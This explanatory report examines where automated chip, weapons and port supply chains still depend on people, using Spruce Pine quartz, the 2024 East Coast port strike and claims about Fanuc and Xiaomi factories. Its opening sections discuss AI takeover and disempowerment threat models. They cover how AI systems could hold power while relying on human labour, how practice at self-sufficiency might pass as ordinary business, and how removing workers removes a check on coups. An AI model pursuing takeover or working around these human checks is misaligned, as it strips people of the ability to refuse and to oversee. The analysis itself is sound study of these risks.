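# Human Chokepoints in Automated Industrial and Military Supply Chains

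## Why it matters where machines still need people

A supply chain is the sequence of sites, firms and workers that turns raw materials into a finished product and delivers it to its users. A human chokepoint is a person or group whose work a supply chain needs and cannot replace before output falls. Companies and armed forces have automated much production and transport, but chips, weapons and military supplies still depend on people at many points, some with few substitutes. Where these people are and how long they will be needed matters for two worries about artificial intelligence (AI). One is that AI systems could permanently escape human control. The other is that a small group of people with enough machines could take power over everyone else.

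### One chain, from quartz to weapon

Spruce Pine, a North Carolina town of about 2,000 people, supplies roughly 70–90% of the world's quartz for the crucibles used in chipmaking, according to the American Ceramic Society. Two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, mine and refine it. Manufacturers melt refined silicon in the crucibles at more than 1,400°C, then dip in a seed crystal and slowly pull out a solid cylinder to slice into wafers. The crucibles require very pure quartz because anything less pure would contaminate the melt, and each one can be used only once.

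Some of these plants employ very few people. The Quartz Corp cut 20 to 30 jobs when it closed its Altapass plant, according to Kay's *The Quartz Corporation closes plant at Altapass*. But a small headcount does not prove that a plant is a chokepoint. The company closed this one because the quartz market was weak, with solar manufacturers in a slump, and it kept another facility in the area open.

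Hurricane Helene provided a better guide to who is necessary when it stopped work at both companies' mines in late September 2024. Sibelco soon announced that its site had only minor damage. Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal* reported that the company's staff were safe and its finished stock was intact, but that it could give no date for reopening because the site had no electricity. On 2 October a reporter walked through both quarries and found neither producing. In Horwitz's *WE’VE GOT A LOT OF PEOPLE KILLED HERE*, a Quartz Corp employee says his colleagues are all out helping their neighbours, and a lineman at the mine entrance counts ten crews working on the power lines. The publisher's affiliated fund held shares in three other materials companies at the time, which is a reason to discount the article's gloomier passages about reopening,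 but Sibelco's own statement supports its account of the power cut. That week, production at the world's main source of crucible quartz depended on electricians from Duke Energy and a contractor, who would not appear on a list of semiconductor workers.

The silicon wafers go to a fab, a factory that makes them into computer chips. Machines do most of the handling, and engineers and technicians keep the machines within tolerance. Much of what these workers know is tacit knowledge, know-how that they use but nobody has written down, such as which settings a particular machine needs or which faults come back.

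Many of the most advanced chips then go to data centres, buildings full of servers, where electricians and technicians continually maintain the power and cooling and replace failed parts. AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-run effects of AI, estimates that a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI systems, lasts about five to seven years. The operator then has to replace it, which requires the fab and the quarry again.

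An armed force may use a data centre to plan operations or sort surveillance images, and it also buys weapons that contain chips, such as guided missiles and drones. The people in the weapons supply chain are assemblers, workers who fill munitions with explosive, inspectors who accept or reject a batch, drivers, and the soldiers who load and maintain the weapons in the field.

### What a takeover would mean for these people

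Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, uses the term in nearly this sense: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares a range of definitions and finds that some allow for recovery while others do not. Its own scale runs from incidents that people can contain fairly easily to human extinction.

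AI takeover is the form of loss of control in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity. Experts disagree widely about how likely takeover or any other loss of control is, mostly because they have different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave, and where people will deploy them.

An AI takeover could leave people alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome from extinction, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but have lost any real influence over the direction of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it. The difference would be large for AI systems running on today's supply chains. If they killed everyone, there would be no linemen to maintain the grid, and the power would fail. AI Impacts calls this suicide for the AI, at least if the system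 has long-term goals that require it to survive. AI systems that ruled over people instead would still have linemen to keep the power on. Cotra, a researcher who works on forecasting takeover risk, finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it securely while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

Machines' need for human labour is a fairly good argument against one kind of catastrophe and a much weaker one against the other. How much weaker depends on what those workers can do besides work.

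### Work, refusal and witness

The lineman at Spruce Pine does work that production needs. He can also refuse to do it at a moment when stopping would hurt production, and he can see what is going on at the site and tell others. These three things go together in an ordinary job, but elsewhere people may be necessary to production without being able to stop it or see what is going on.

Production can depend on human workers who are unable to refuse the work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra asks the journalist Timothy B. Lee to imagine AI-directed labour, in which unskilled workers wear cameras on their heads and do physical work by following an AI system's instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks a whole society could run this way a decade or more before robots could do everything that people do, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Whether the workers could refuse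 matters because, if they are free to leave, they hold a great deal of power over the system that directs them. If someone coerces them, or if each one is easy to replace, they still do the work but have no say.

Milder pressures also make refusal harder. Gordon noted in *The Charlotte Observer* after the hurricane that Sibelco is the top employer in its county, so a miner who walked out would risk his neighbours' wages as well as his own.

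People can also do a job without seeing much of what their work is used for. Rick Singleton, Sibelco's director of operations and a second-generation miner, told Horwitz that most people outside the business see only a mine and a source of good jobs. Singleton knows what the quartz is for, but even he cannot tell from the quarry whether a given truckload will help make a phone or a missile, so a miner with strong views about missiles would have no information to act on.

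A person can have the power to refuse without doing any productive work. An example is the officer who holds the second of two keys to a missile launcher. If an engineer rewired the launcher to need only one key, it would work just as well, but only one person would be able to refuse to launch.

AI Impacts argues that an AI system planning to outlive humanity would first have to test whether it could run a power grid or make its own chips, because relying on untested skills to survive would be reckless. People would notice such practice much more easily than a hidden goal. The person who notices could be a night cleaner or a neighbour who has no part in the process and no power to halt it.

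This argument assumes that the practice would look strange, but it might look like ordinary business. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on the tacit knowledge of fab workers simply because it is profitable. In that case, witnesses would see more robots on the floor and fewer colleagues, as they had for years. To raise an alarm, they would need some idea of what counts as alarming and somebody to tell.

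### Chokepoints that belong to firms and countries

Most writing about chokepoints in the chip industry concerns companies and governments. The standard example is ASML, the Dutch company that is the only supplier of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on advanced chips. Tom's Hardware expects ASML's sales to climb as newer chips need more layers printed this way. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists several stages that one or a few firms dominate, including advanced chip fabrication, where the Taiwanese company TSMC is central, and high-bandwidth memory, which a small group of Korean and US firms supplies.

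A sole supplier may contain human chokepoints, but it is not itself one. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 lists more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers. The company could lose many of those employees without missing a delivery, while the loss of some small team might hold up every machine. Knowing that ASML is a sole supplier does not identify that team. If robots did every job at ASML, it would still be a sole supplier, and governments would still quarrel over where it may sell its machines, but no worker could stop production.

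A bipartisan US bill, the MATCH Act, would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China and would put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch trade minister told parliament on 26 November 2026 that his government opposes the bill's reach beyond US borders and is working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop it. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) relays this from Bloomberg and Reuters in *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper with an obvious interest in the dispute. Because people service the machines, the bill would also restrict what individual engineers can do. The US government would make the decision and ASML would comply, so even an engineer willing to repair a machine in China would stay at home.

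Political scientists have found a similar split among states between the power to watch and the power to stop. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that a state with authority over the hubs of a global network can gain two separate powers, to watch what passes through them (the "panopticon effect") and to cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States and its allies could do both in the messaging system that banks use for international transfers. On the internet, the United States could oblige companies to hand over information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off.

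Country-level chokepoints also affect weapons production. China's restrictions on heavy rare earths and permanent magnets in April 2025 quickly disrupted defence supply chains in allied countries, according to research cited in *When the Chips Are Down*, by the consultancy BRG. BRG also warns against concluding too much from this, since China does not control the tools, software or human knowledge needed for advanced chipmaking. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) makes the same point about South Korea, whose powerful memory producers import machinery and chemicals. This evidence helps explain which governments can put pressure on which, but it is little help in working out how many people a factory needs.

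### The human in the loop

Discussions of AI in weapons and other high-stakes settings often focus on whether there is a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve a machine's decision before it takes effect. Like the officer with the second key, this person has a formal chance to refuse and can see some of what is happening, but she may do no work that the system needs. Her employer could remove the approval step and output would continue, probably faster. By contrast, output falls when a fab loses its maintenance engineers, whatever the software settings are.

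People's ability to refuse may be a weaker check than it looks, because they tend to accept what an automated system suggests, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a mistake when the correction took extra effort or when they held a more favourable view of AI. Approving an air strike is very different from labelling data, and the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Still, an approver who sees hundreds of mostly sound recommendations a day is in roughly the same position as those participants.

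Some people both do the physical work and approve it. When an engineer repairs a machine and then signs it off as safe, nobody can remove the engineer's veto without also finding someone else to do the repair, so it is harder to remove than the veto of someone who only signs.

### Two questions

The first question is whether AI systems could keep going without people. Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for the extreme case, in which AI systems, with their chips, power and robots, could keep running and multiplying if all humans died. Short of that, it matters which people are still necessary and whether they could refuse if they had reason to.

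The second is whether people who control machines could act without the consent of others. People who seize or keep power by force have needed soldiers, drivers, mechanics and clerks, some of whom may refuse to help or may reveal the plans. Machines that do those jobs would remove that check even if they obeyed their owners perfectly. AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI systems to seize a state, are therefore a separate danger from AI takeover.

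Whether an AI system could run a factory without people and whether a human leader could run it without broad support can have different answers. If a plant needs 50 technicians, an AI system could not run it without them, but a general who had their loyalty would need nobody else's agreement to keep it running.

### Why automation goes ahead anyway

People usually automate jobs for ordinary reasons, some of them good, and hardly anyone does it to remove a person who might refuse.

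One problem is a shortage of workers. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, said that whenever Americans discuss bringing chip production home, they run into a lack of people with the right training. Old industrial towns have a similar problem. Singleton is a miner, as his father was, but his son went into horticulture.

Saving on labor may be a weak reason to automate fabs further. Lee pointed out that replacing a fab's staff would save several thousand salaries, but he was not sure that the fab would run much faster. He suspects that fabs have already automated most of their routine tasks and that the remaining people are there to fix what breaks. Cotra thinks manufacturers would gain more from expansion. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, so anything that lets manufacturers build and staff new fabs sooner is worth a lot of money, and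 Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable. Cotra expects that once AI systems can handle every part of their own production, AI companies, fabs and equipment makers will race to let them.

Safety is another reason to replace people with machines. Repairing high-voltage lines after a storm and handling explosives are both dangerous. An employer who can send a machine instead has a strong moral case for doing so. The case is stronger still in war, because an unmanned supply vehicle can cross ground under fire without risking a driver's life.

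Armed forces also worry that an opponent will automate first. Bengio and colleagues list strategic pressure and the belief that early adopters gain a lasting advantage among the factors that shape where organisations deploy AI. A commander under that pressure will consider that automation keeps drivers out of danger, but is less likely to consider that it also removes drivers who might have turned back.

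## How to tell whether a group of workers can stop production

Whether miners, crane operators or fab engineers can stop production depends on how long output can continue without them, how long it takes to replace them, and whether they can refuse together. Similarly, a driver who turns back stops a delivery only if nobody else can take over before the troops waiting for it run out of supplies.

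### The test

The first step is to consider what would happen to production if everyone who does a particular task were absent tomorrow. Defining the group by task is safer than defining it by job title, because supervisors, contractors or recently retired staff may be able to do the same work, and an employer will call on them first.

The next step is to find out what stops when the workers leave, and how soon. A crane stops as soon as its operator leaves, but a machine in a chip factory may run for some time without its technicians. Much of their work is preventive maintenance, which means inspecting and calibrating equipment and replacing parts on a schedule so that it doesn't fail. If nothing stops even after many months, the group is not a chokepoint, even if its members are highly skilled.

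The next step is to measure buffer time, which is how long output continues on stocks and spare capacity after the group stops working. Buffer time varies along the supply chain. A port has almost none because it cannot unload next week's ships in advance, so a walkout stops the cranes on the first morning. An inland supermarket may have weeks of tinned food, so the same walkout empties its shelves much later, if at all.

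The next step is to measure replacement time, which is how long it takes to find, train and approve other people or machines to do the work. A qualified electrician may still have to wait for a security clearance. If the whole group has left, the people who would have trained the replacements are gone too.

The final test is whether the workers can act together. If they cannot coordinate, or can be forced to work, they cannot use the supply chain's dependence on them as a veto. Their ability to coordinate does not affect whether the supply chain depends on them. A hurricane that keeps away workers who would never have gone on strike reduces output just as a strike would.

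If nobody in the group comes back, the stoppage lasts for replacement time minus buffer time. If the result is zero or less, there is no stoppage. For example, suppose two hypothetical factories each hold 30 days of finished stock. At the first, training replacements takes 30 days, so they are ready when the stock runs out and customers notice nothing. At the second, training takes 540 days, so customers go without for 510 days. The calculation does not include the number of workers, so three specialists at the second factory could cause a longer stoppage than 3,000 assemblers at the first.

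An employer can reduce a group's ability to stop production by stockpiling finished goods before a labour contract expires, or by simplifying the job so that newcomers learn it quickly. For example, Hadrian, a US maker of weapons parts, simplified its jobs and trains new workers in about 30 days. Stockpiling is a good defence only when workers can be replaced quickly, since few factories can afford to keep 540 days of finished goods.

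The subtraction gives the longest stoppage a group could cause. That figure is right if its members have died or fled, but strikers usually come back, so judging a strike also requires knowing how long they can hold out. If the specialists at the 540-day factory can go only 60 days without wages, stock covers the first 30 days and deliveries stop for the other 30.

### Where a group's strength comes from

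A group's strength can come from its numbers, a rare skill, its position in the chain or its organisation. Erik Olin Wright's *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (2000) distinguished "structural power", which workers have because of their place in the economy, from "associational power", which they have because they belong to unions, parties and similar bodies. Beverly Silver's *Forces of Labor* (2003) divided structural power in two. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when their skills are scarce or other jobs are plentiful, and workplace bargaining power when a local stoppage at their point in production would spread. Other researchers call workplace bargaining power positional power.

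These ideas fit the test fairly well. Workers with a rare skill take longer to replace. Their position in production determines how much stops and how soon, which is why Silver thought that just-in-time production, in which factories keep very little stock, had strengthened car workers. Organisation determines whether a group can act together and how long it can hold out. Group size is harder to fit, because a larger group takes longer to replace but has more trouble agreeing on a plan.

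Even a very small group of workers can stop production if they hold the right jobs. At the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, about 250 watchmen, roughly 2% of the workforce, check in trucks and employees at the terminal gates and guard cargo. During contract talks in November 2026, their employers' association said that a strike would disrupt terminals handling more than half of the two ports' cargo, including about 85% of Long Beach's, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026). The estimate was never tested, because the two sides soon came to terms, as gCaptain's *Southern California Port Employers, Watchmen Union Reach Tentative Deal* (2026) reported on 21 November. It also doesn't account for how quickly the watchmen could be replaced. If stand-ins could learn to check trucks in a week, a strike would stop cargo for only about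 a week. Coal miners had a stronger version of the same advantage a century ago and used it to gain political power.

### The port strike of October 2024

A much larger group of dockworkers, on the East and Gulf Coasts, had numbers and organisation as well as position. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), went on strike on 1 October 2024, after its contract with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), a group of shipping lines, terminal operators and port associations, expired at the end of September. FreightWaves' *Port strike ends as ILA, USMX agree on hefty wage hike* counted 45,000 strikers at 36 ports from New England to Texas. Container shipping may need fewer people than that, since FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* later put the number of container workers under the contract at 24,000. The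 strike was the union's first along the whole coast since 1977, according to Labor Notes' *Port Strike Ends, Workers Win $24 Wage Increase* (2024).

The strike lasted three days. SupplyChainBrain's *Dockworker Union Ratifies Six-Year Contract at Eastern U.S. Ports* reports that it halted about half of the country's container trade and left dozens of ships waiting, and that the backlog took weeks to clear. Subtracting buffer time from replacement time does not account for disruption that continues after a strike ends.

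Top pay before the strike was $39 an hour. The union wanted a 77% raise over six years, and the employers had offered nearly 50%. They settled on about 62%, which raises top pay to $63 an hour by the end of the contract, according to Maritime Professional's *East Coast Port Strike Ends* (2024). That is at least $4.50 an hour more than top pay would have been under the employers' offer.

President Biden's actions, as well as the strikers' position, influenced the employers. He publicly criticised the employers and declined to use the Taft-Hartley Act, under which a president can ask a court to suspend a strike for 80 days. If he had used it, the workers could not have struck again until late December, even though their position would have been the same. The strike also ended much too early to show how long it would take to recruit and train tens of thousands of replacements at 36 ports.

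The dockworkers wanted higher pay and protection from driverless trucks, automated cranes and automated gates, as Fortune (2024) reported. Their expiring contract already barred semi-automated equipment until both sides agreed on staffing and protections for workers. They had seen driverless vehicles eliminate hundreds of port jobs in California, which lacked such rules. The October deal settled wages and extended the old contract to 15 January 2025 so that the two sides could keep negotiating over automation.

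Angell (2024), in *Zero automation tolerance*, reports that the union broke off talks in November because the employers had proposed allowing semi-automated equipment. The two sides reached a compromise on 8 January, a week before the deadline. A source told Fortune (2025) that ports would get more freedom to modernise but would have to hire new workers when they did. Union members ratified the contract on 25 February, according to The Maritime Executive (2025), with nearly 99% of voters in favour by the union's count.

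### What the contract requires

USMX's *Master Contract*, signed on 11 March 2025, runs until 30 September 2030. It raises top pay in six steps, to $54 in October 2026 and $63 in October 2029. It bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction", and remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships. Employers may not use automation or AI for clerical work. A union clerk must check every movement through the gate by eye, live rather than from a recording.

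These bans keep out the kind of automation used at the Long Beach Container Terminal, where autonomous trucks and cranes do the work of human operators, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. Read literally, though, the definition of full automation is narrow, because a terminal with a single person at a control desk would not be devoid of human interaction. The contract's staffing rule probably protects more jobs. Each new stacking crane in the yard must have at least one union operator, who may work remotely, whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. When it is serving only ships, local negotiators set the number of operators.

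Before buying partly automated equipment, an employer must write to the union, describing the machine and the staff it will need. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree. If they fail, a committee with three members from each side has 30 days to settle what is left. Any remaining dispute goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days, and the arbitrator's ruling is final. The union therefore cannot veto a machine, but it can delay one by about six months, plus the time arbitration takes.

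In return, the union gave up most of its right to strike until 2030, but it kept a few exceptions, including one for technology. The union can ask for an outside audit of any new system. If the auditor finds a violation, the terminal operator pays $10,000 a day, and if the operator refuses to acknowledge the violation, the dockworkers may stop work. The contract also gives some union clerks read-only accounts in the terminal's software to see who has entered or changed information and whether someone else is doing union work. Members may also refuse to cross another union's picket line, so a few hundred strikers in a different trade could perhaps close a terminal they could not have stopped alone.

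USMX and the union also agreed that supervisors may not do dockworkers' jobs. The rule can make dockworkers slower to replace, because managers who know the equipment are usually an employer's quickest substitutes.

### How the terms have worked

The terms soon caused a dispute in Norfolk, Virginia. The state's port authority had ordered 36 semi-automated stacking cranes under a $150 million contract, and the first had arrived by April 2025, according to The New York Sun's *Longshoremen Union Sues To Block Efforts To Improve Automation, Efficiency*, an article openly hostile to the union. In August the union sued the authority, claiming that the port had brought in the cranes without consulting it, and asked the court to block any more of them.

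Chirls, in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*, reports that a federal judge dismissed the union's case in February 2026, mainly because of technical problems with the filing. New cranes were already standing at the terminal in late 2025, before the ruling. The union may file again, and the dismissal does not settle whether anyone broke the contract. In its defence, the port authority argued that it was not bound by the contract because it was not the employer. Virginia law forbids state agencies to bargain with unions, so a separate operating company employs the dockworkers and belongs to the employers' group that negotiated the contract. If the authority's argument succeeds, an owner could escape contractual limits on automation by buying the machines through a body that never agreed to those limits.

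The union is still campaigning against automation. In the ILA's *Longshoremen Newsletter* (2026), Dennis Daggett, the union's co-chair on the joint technology committee, argues that the usual productivity comparisons unfairly favor automated terminals. He writes that many of those terminals only move containers from one ship to another, while American ports also handle trucks, railways and customs. Daggett has a stake in the answer, but he is right that a fair comparison requires terminals that do the same work.

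Norfolk is a single case, and the contract has almost four years left. So far, the case suggests that workers who can stop half of a country's container trade can win firm promises about staffing, but may struggle to enforce them once they have agreed not to strike.

### Hard cases

Several kinds of worker strain the definition of a human chokepoint.

The law may require an inspector to sign off on every batch even though the machines would run just as well without her. If she were removed, the line would keep moving, but the warehouse would fill with goods that the company cannot legally sell. She is therefore a chokepoint only if output is measured in lawful deliveries rather than finished goods. Replacing her could take as little as an afternoon, because a government could waive the rule. She can hold up a company that obeys the law, but an AI system or a military junta that ignored the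 law could ship the goods without her signature. The clerks who watch the port gates may be in a similar position, if software could do the checking and only the contract requires a person. A terminal that replaced them could owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, and would risk a strike.

A worker whom an employer can replace in a month may still be a chokepoint if the employer holds little stock. With 30 days of stock (these figures are invented too), customers notice nothing, but with only five, deliveries stop for 25 days. The number of people who leave at once also matters, because a company that can train one newcomer in a month might need a year to train 200 with the same instructors.

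A rare specialist may work remotely, diagnosing faults over a video link from another country. She is still a chokepoint if the machines depend on her, though distance affects how she can use that position. If she looks after a dozen plants, her refusal to work could stop all of them. But she sees only what the cameras show, and she may never have met the factory workers whose support she would want in a dispute. The dockworkers seem to have worried about distance too. Under their contract, if technology allows an employer to move port work to another site, that site must be in the port area and staffed by union members.

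Some groups could stop production but do not know it. The linemen at Spruce Pine may never have thought of themselves as part of the chip industry, but they still meet the definition of a chokepoint because the supply chain needs their work. If they considered that work unimportant, they would not think of threatening to withhold it, so they would be little obstacle to a person trying to seize power. That could change quickly if somebody told them. In Los Angeles and Long Beach, the employers themselves announced how much cargo 250 watchmen could hold up.

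## How to check a claim that a factory runs without people

If a factory needs no workers, workers cannot stop it, so it contains no human chokepoint. Companies and reporters say that "dark factories" run without people, using machines that can supposedly work with the lights off. The term is loose. Siemens' *Lights-out factory* describes such a plant as having both "minimal human activity" and "zero human intervention onsite", and allows for people who monitor it from elsewhere and respond to alerts. A plant that fits this description could still stop within a day if a dozen people ignored the alerts.

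### What to ask

A reader can detect most of the exaggeration by asking how long the plant runs without people, which stages run that way, who repairs the machines, who works remotely or for contractors, and who supplies the parts.

A plant said to run without people may do so only overnight. The Wall Street Journal's *Working Without Workers* (2002) describes a Connecticut gear maker where 14 moulding machines worked in the dark and people collected the gears in the morning. If the morning shift had stayed at home, the machines would have kept going until the boxes were full or something jammed. Such a plant still needs workers, and the time it can run unattended is a kind of buffer that determines how soon a walkout would disrupt production.

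The claim may also cover only a few stages of production. A Rhode Island metal-stamping firm in the same article left its machines unattended from 3 p.m. to 10:30 p.m., but made only about 5% of its products that way. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi opened an air-conditioner plant in Wuhan in December 2025 and claims full automation for two of its workshops, according to All About Industries. Xiaomi says these workshops need no human intervention "under normal conditions", which leaves out the faults that require a technician.

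Unattended running tends to fail when a machine needs repair. An engineering professor told The Wall Street Journal about a small machine shop where a die broke one night with nobody there and no alarm fitted. In the morning the staff found parts all over the floor, and the shop had lost its profit for the quarter.

The people who do the repairs may not be on site or on the payroll. Air Products, an industrial-gas company, had operators at home who each watched several small plants, tried to restart a failed process over a telephone line, and drove to the plant if that did not work. The plants were empty most of the time, but one operator's refusal could have affected every plant he watched. In 2023, Xiaomi used a contractor to recruit more than 100 people, including repairmen, for its Beijing car plant, according to CarNewsChina's *Xiaomi started recruitment for its Beijing plant, HR contractor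 says* (2023). If a contractor stays on as the employer, a factory can truthfully report fewer staff than it needs.

The question about parts matters because a company can automate final assembly and buy in components that other people made by hand.

### Fanuc's month alone

The most famous claim concerns Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots and machine-tool controls. CNN Money reported in 2003 that robots at its site near Mount Fuji were building about 50 other robots a day, unsupervised for up to a month. New Atlas' *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year* repeated the figures two decades later. Taken literally, they mean that up to 1,500 finished robots would accumulate before anyone checked the site. A 2017 Bloomberg profile, summarised in Slashdot's *The Factory Where Robots Build Robots*, describes lines that stop only when storage space runs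 out, so people or machines must keep clearing the warehouse for production to continue.

Visitors to Fanuc's factories have seen people working there, though very few. Tilley, an automation specialist at the consultancy McKinsey, puts the staff of one Fanuc plant at four per shift. BLDGBLOG (2010) quotes a Bloomberg Businessweek passage with a similar figure, perhaps four people on a floor the size of a football field. If the plant runs three shifts, four per shift means at least 12 people a day, and more to cover weekends and holidays. *More Robots = More Jobs* (Anderson, 2014) describes an open house at the site, which then had more than 2,700 robots in 20 factories. The whole crowd turned to stare at one worker, who was carrying what looked like cleaning or lubricating equipment. If so, he was doing the preventive maintenance that makes long unattended runs possible.

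Fanuc's *Introduction of Factories* promises unmanned operation for long hours, "including nights and weekends", only for the factories that machine parts. Robots also do all the mounting and testing of one type of motor electronics. But people work alongside robots to assemble spindles for Fanuc's machine tools and heavy parts for its moulding machines, and Bloomberg put the automated share of the company's assembly work at about 80%. Fanuc relies less than most companies on outside suppliers for parts, since it casts, presses, moulds and paints many of its own. The evidence supports the claim that Fanuc can machine parts over a weekend with nobody there, but not that it can make robots indefinitely without people.

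### Xiaomi's ten million phones

Such a claim can grow as it is repeated, as happened with Xiaomi's phone factory in Changping, Beijing. When the plant opened in February 2024, Xinhua's *China's Xiaomi opens new factory in Beijing* (2024) reported that robotic systems did the majority of the work. Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, then said that "100% of the key processes are automated". New Atlas interpreted this as meaning that no humans worked on the lines, though it also noted a few gowned people in a control room. By July 2025, coverage had dropped the qualifier "key". *No lights, no workers* (Lam, 2025) described the plant as running "without any human presence", and BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People* also reported no human workers on site.

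Reporters who went inside found plenty of workers. Zhakiyanova counted about 220 on a 310-metre production line, where they inspect phones and intervene when something goes wrong (*Inside Xiaomi's Beijing factory*, 2026). Schmidt saw others cleaning camera lenses under a microscope (*Factory visit at Xiaomi*). Duc adds that people load components into the circuit-board machines and move finished phones to the machines that pack them (*Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*, 2026). The news site that published Duc's article had reported an empty plant a little over five months earlier. Xiaomi organised at least some of these visits and had no reason to exaggerate its staff numbers, so 220 is probably not too high.

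The output figures also need checking. BGR converts the plant's capacity of 10 million phones a year into one phone per second, but a year has 31,536,000 seconds, so that rate would produce more than 31 million phones. Ten million a year is one every 3.15 seconds, the rate that SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* gives.

*One Smartphone Every Six Seconds* (Chiang, 2025) reports that Xiaomi advertises a pace of one phone every six seconds. A line that kept up that pace all year would make 5.26 million phones, so two such lines could reach the plant's capacity, yet the plant has 11. Perhaps most lines are slower or stand idle for much of the day. Until Xiaomi explains this, nobody can work out the plant's total staff from the 220 on one line. Multiplying by 11 gives 2,420, which may be far too high, but a total of 220 may be far too low.

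Xiaomi's headline figure is 81% automation, but neither Zhakiyanova nor Schmidt explains what it is a percentage of. If it refers to the 200 or more steps that Schmidt mentions, people still take part in about 38 of them. Schmidt's staffing figures are more useful. A conventional line needed around 450 employees to make 300 phones an hour, and the new one needs 220 to make 600. If those are the numbers at work at any one time, labour per phone fell from 90 minutes to 22, a cut of 76%. The number of workers on the line fell by only 51%, so about half remain, rather than the fifth that a reader might expect from "81% automated".

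Even with no staff at all, the plant would remove few people from Xiaomi's supply chain. Xiaomi shipped 165.2 million phones in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and the plant running at full capacity would make about 6% of that number. The Changping plant also depends on other companies' components, such as memory chips, and automating it does not affect their price. In the second quarter of 2026, Xiaomi shipped 26.5% fewer phones than a year earlier. Xiaomi's *Results Announcement for the Three and Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) attributes the fall partly to expensive components weakening demand.

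### Why a few people stay

A long production line needs help more often than any one of its stages. If each stage runs without help 99% of the time and fails independently of the others, ten stages in a row run without help 90% of the time (0.99^10), a hundred stages 37%, and 200 stages 13%. For a 200-stage line to need no help 99% of the time, each stage would have to manage 99.995%. Lines that hold half-finished goods between stages do somewhat better, because one machine can stop for a while without stopping the next.

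A few technicians can look after the whole hundred-stage line because, on average, only one stage needs help at any moment. But at least one stage needs their help 63% of the time.

Newer, more flexible robots are still well short of 99% on some tasks. Xiaomi raised its robots' success rate at loading nuts in its car plant from 90.2% to 98%, and reports 90% for each of two newer jobs there, sorting console covers and folding boxes. If those three jobs were done in sequence, all three would succeed only 79% of the time.

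Cost also keeps people in factories. An IBM manager told The Wall Street Journal that his company had once imagined assembling printers without people, but found that "to get the last person out cost a ton of money". IBM got more benefit from designing products that were easier to assemble. The last tasks left to people are often rare or irregular, so a machine built for one of them would save little labour. Switching to a new product is one such task. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped*, people must reprogram the robots at Fanuc and Xiaomi whenever the process changes, because their motions are so repetitive. Schmidt reports that Xiaomi has cut the time to convert a line to a new phone from a week to ten hours, but the work is still necessary.

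### The people who are left

Suppose a factory has 1,000 workers, and machines take over 95% of the labour hours that each unit requires. The factory then needs only 50 workers if output stays the same, but all 1,000 if output grows twentyfold. Xiaomi's line falls between these cases, since it doubled its output and halved its staff. It would have needed all 450 workers if output had roughly quadrupled.

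In both versions of the example, output per worker is now 20 times as high. If the remaining 50 do something that every unit requires, they can stop as much production as the original 1,000 could, and they can agree on a plan much more easily. But 50 people are also easier for an employer to buy off or intimidate, so whether the workers gain power depends on which side organises first.

Economists have a model for why automation makes the remaining human work more valuable. In Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, one bad step ruins the whole product. David Autor applied this idea to automation in 2015, in a passage reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022). When machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps are worth more because less of that work is wasted. *O-Ring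 Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds that a worker relieved of one task can spend more time on the others and do them better, so in its model partial automation can raise workers' income. It concludes that when tasks depend on one another, averages of how many tasks machines can do overstate job losses, and the bottlenecks matter more. Similarly, Xiaomi's 81% figure doesn't show whether the other 19% is packing boxes or diagnosing faults.

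### Fewer workers, or workers who are easier to replace

Automation can weaken a human chokepoint by reducing the number of people or by making them easier to replace. These changes often happen together, but either can happen without the other.

Suppose the 50 remaining workers are technicians who need 18 months of training. The company keeps all 50 but installs machines that diagnose their own faults and show a worker which module to swap. It can now train a substitute in a week, so the technicians have lost nearly all their power to stop production. Now suppose the company instead cuts the 50 technicians to five, who must know everything the 50 knew. Although 90% of the jobs are gone, those five could stop the plant for as long as the 50 could, perhaps longer if the junior jobs in which people used to learn the trade have disappeared.

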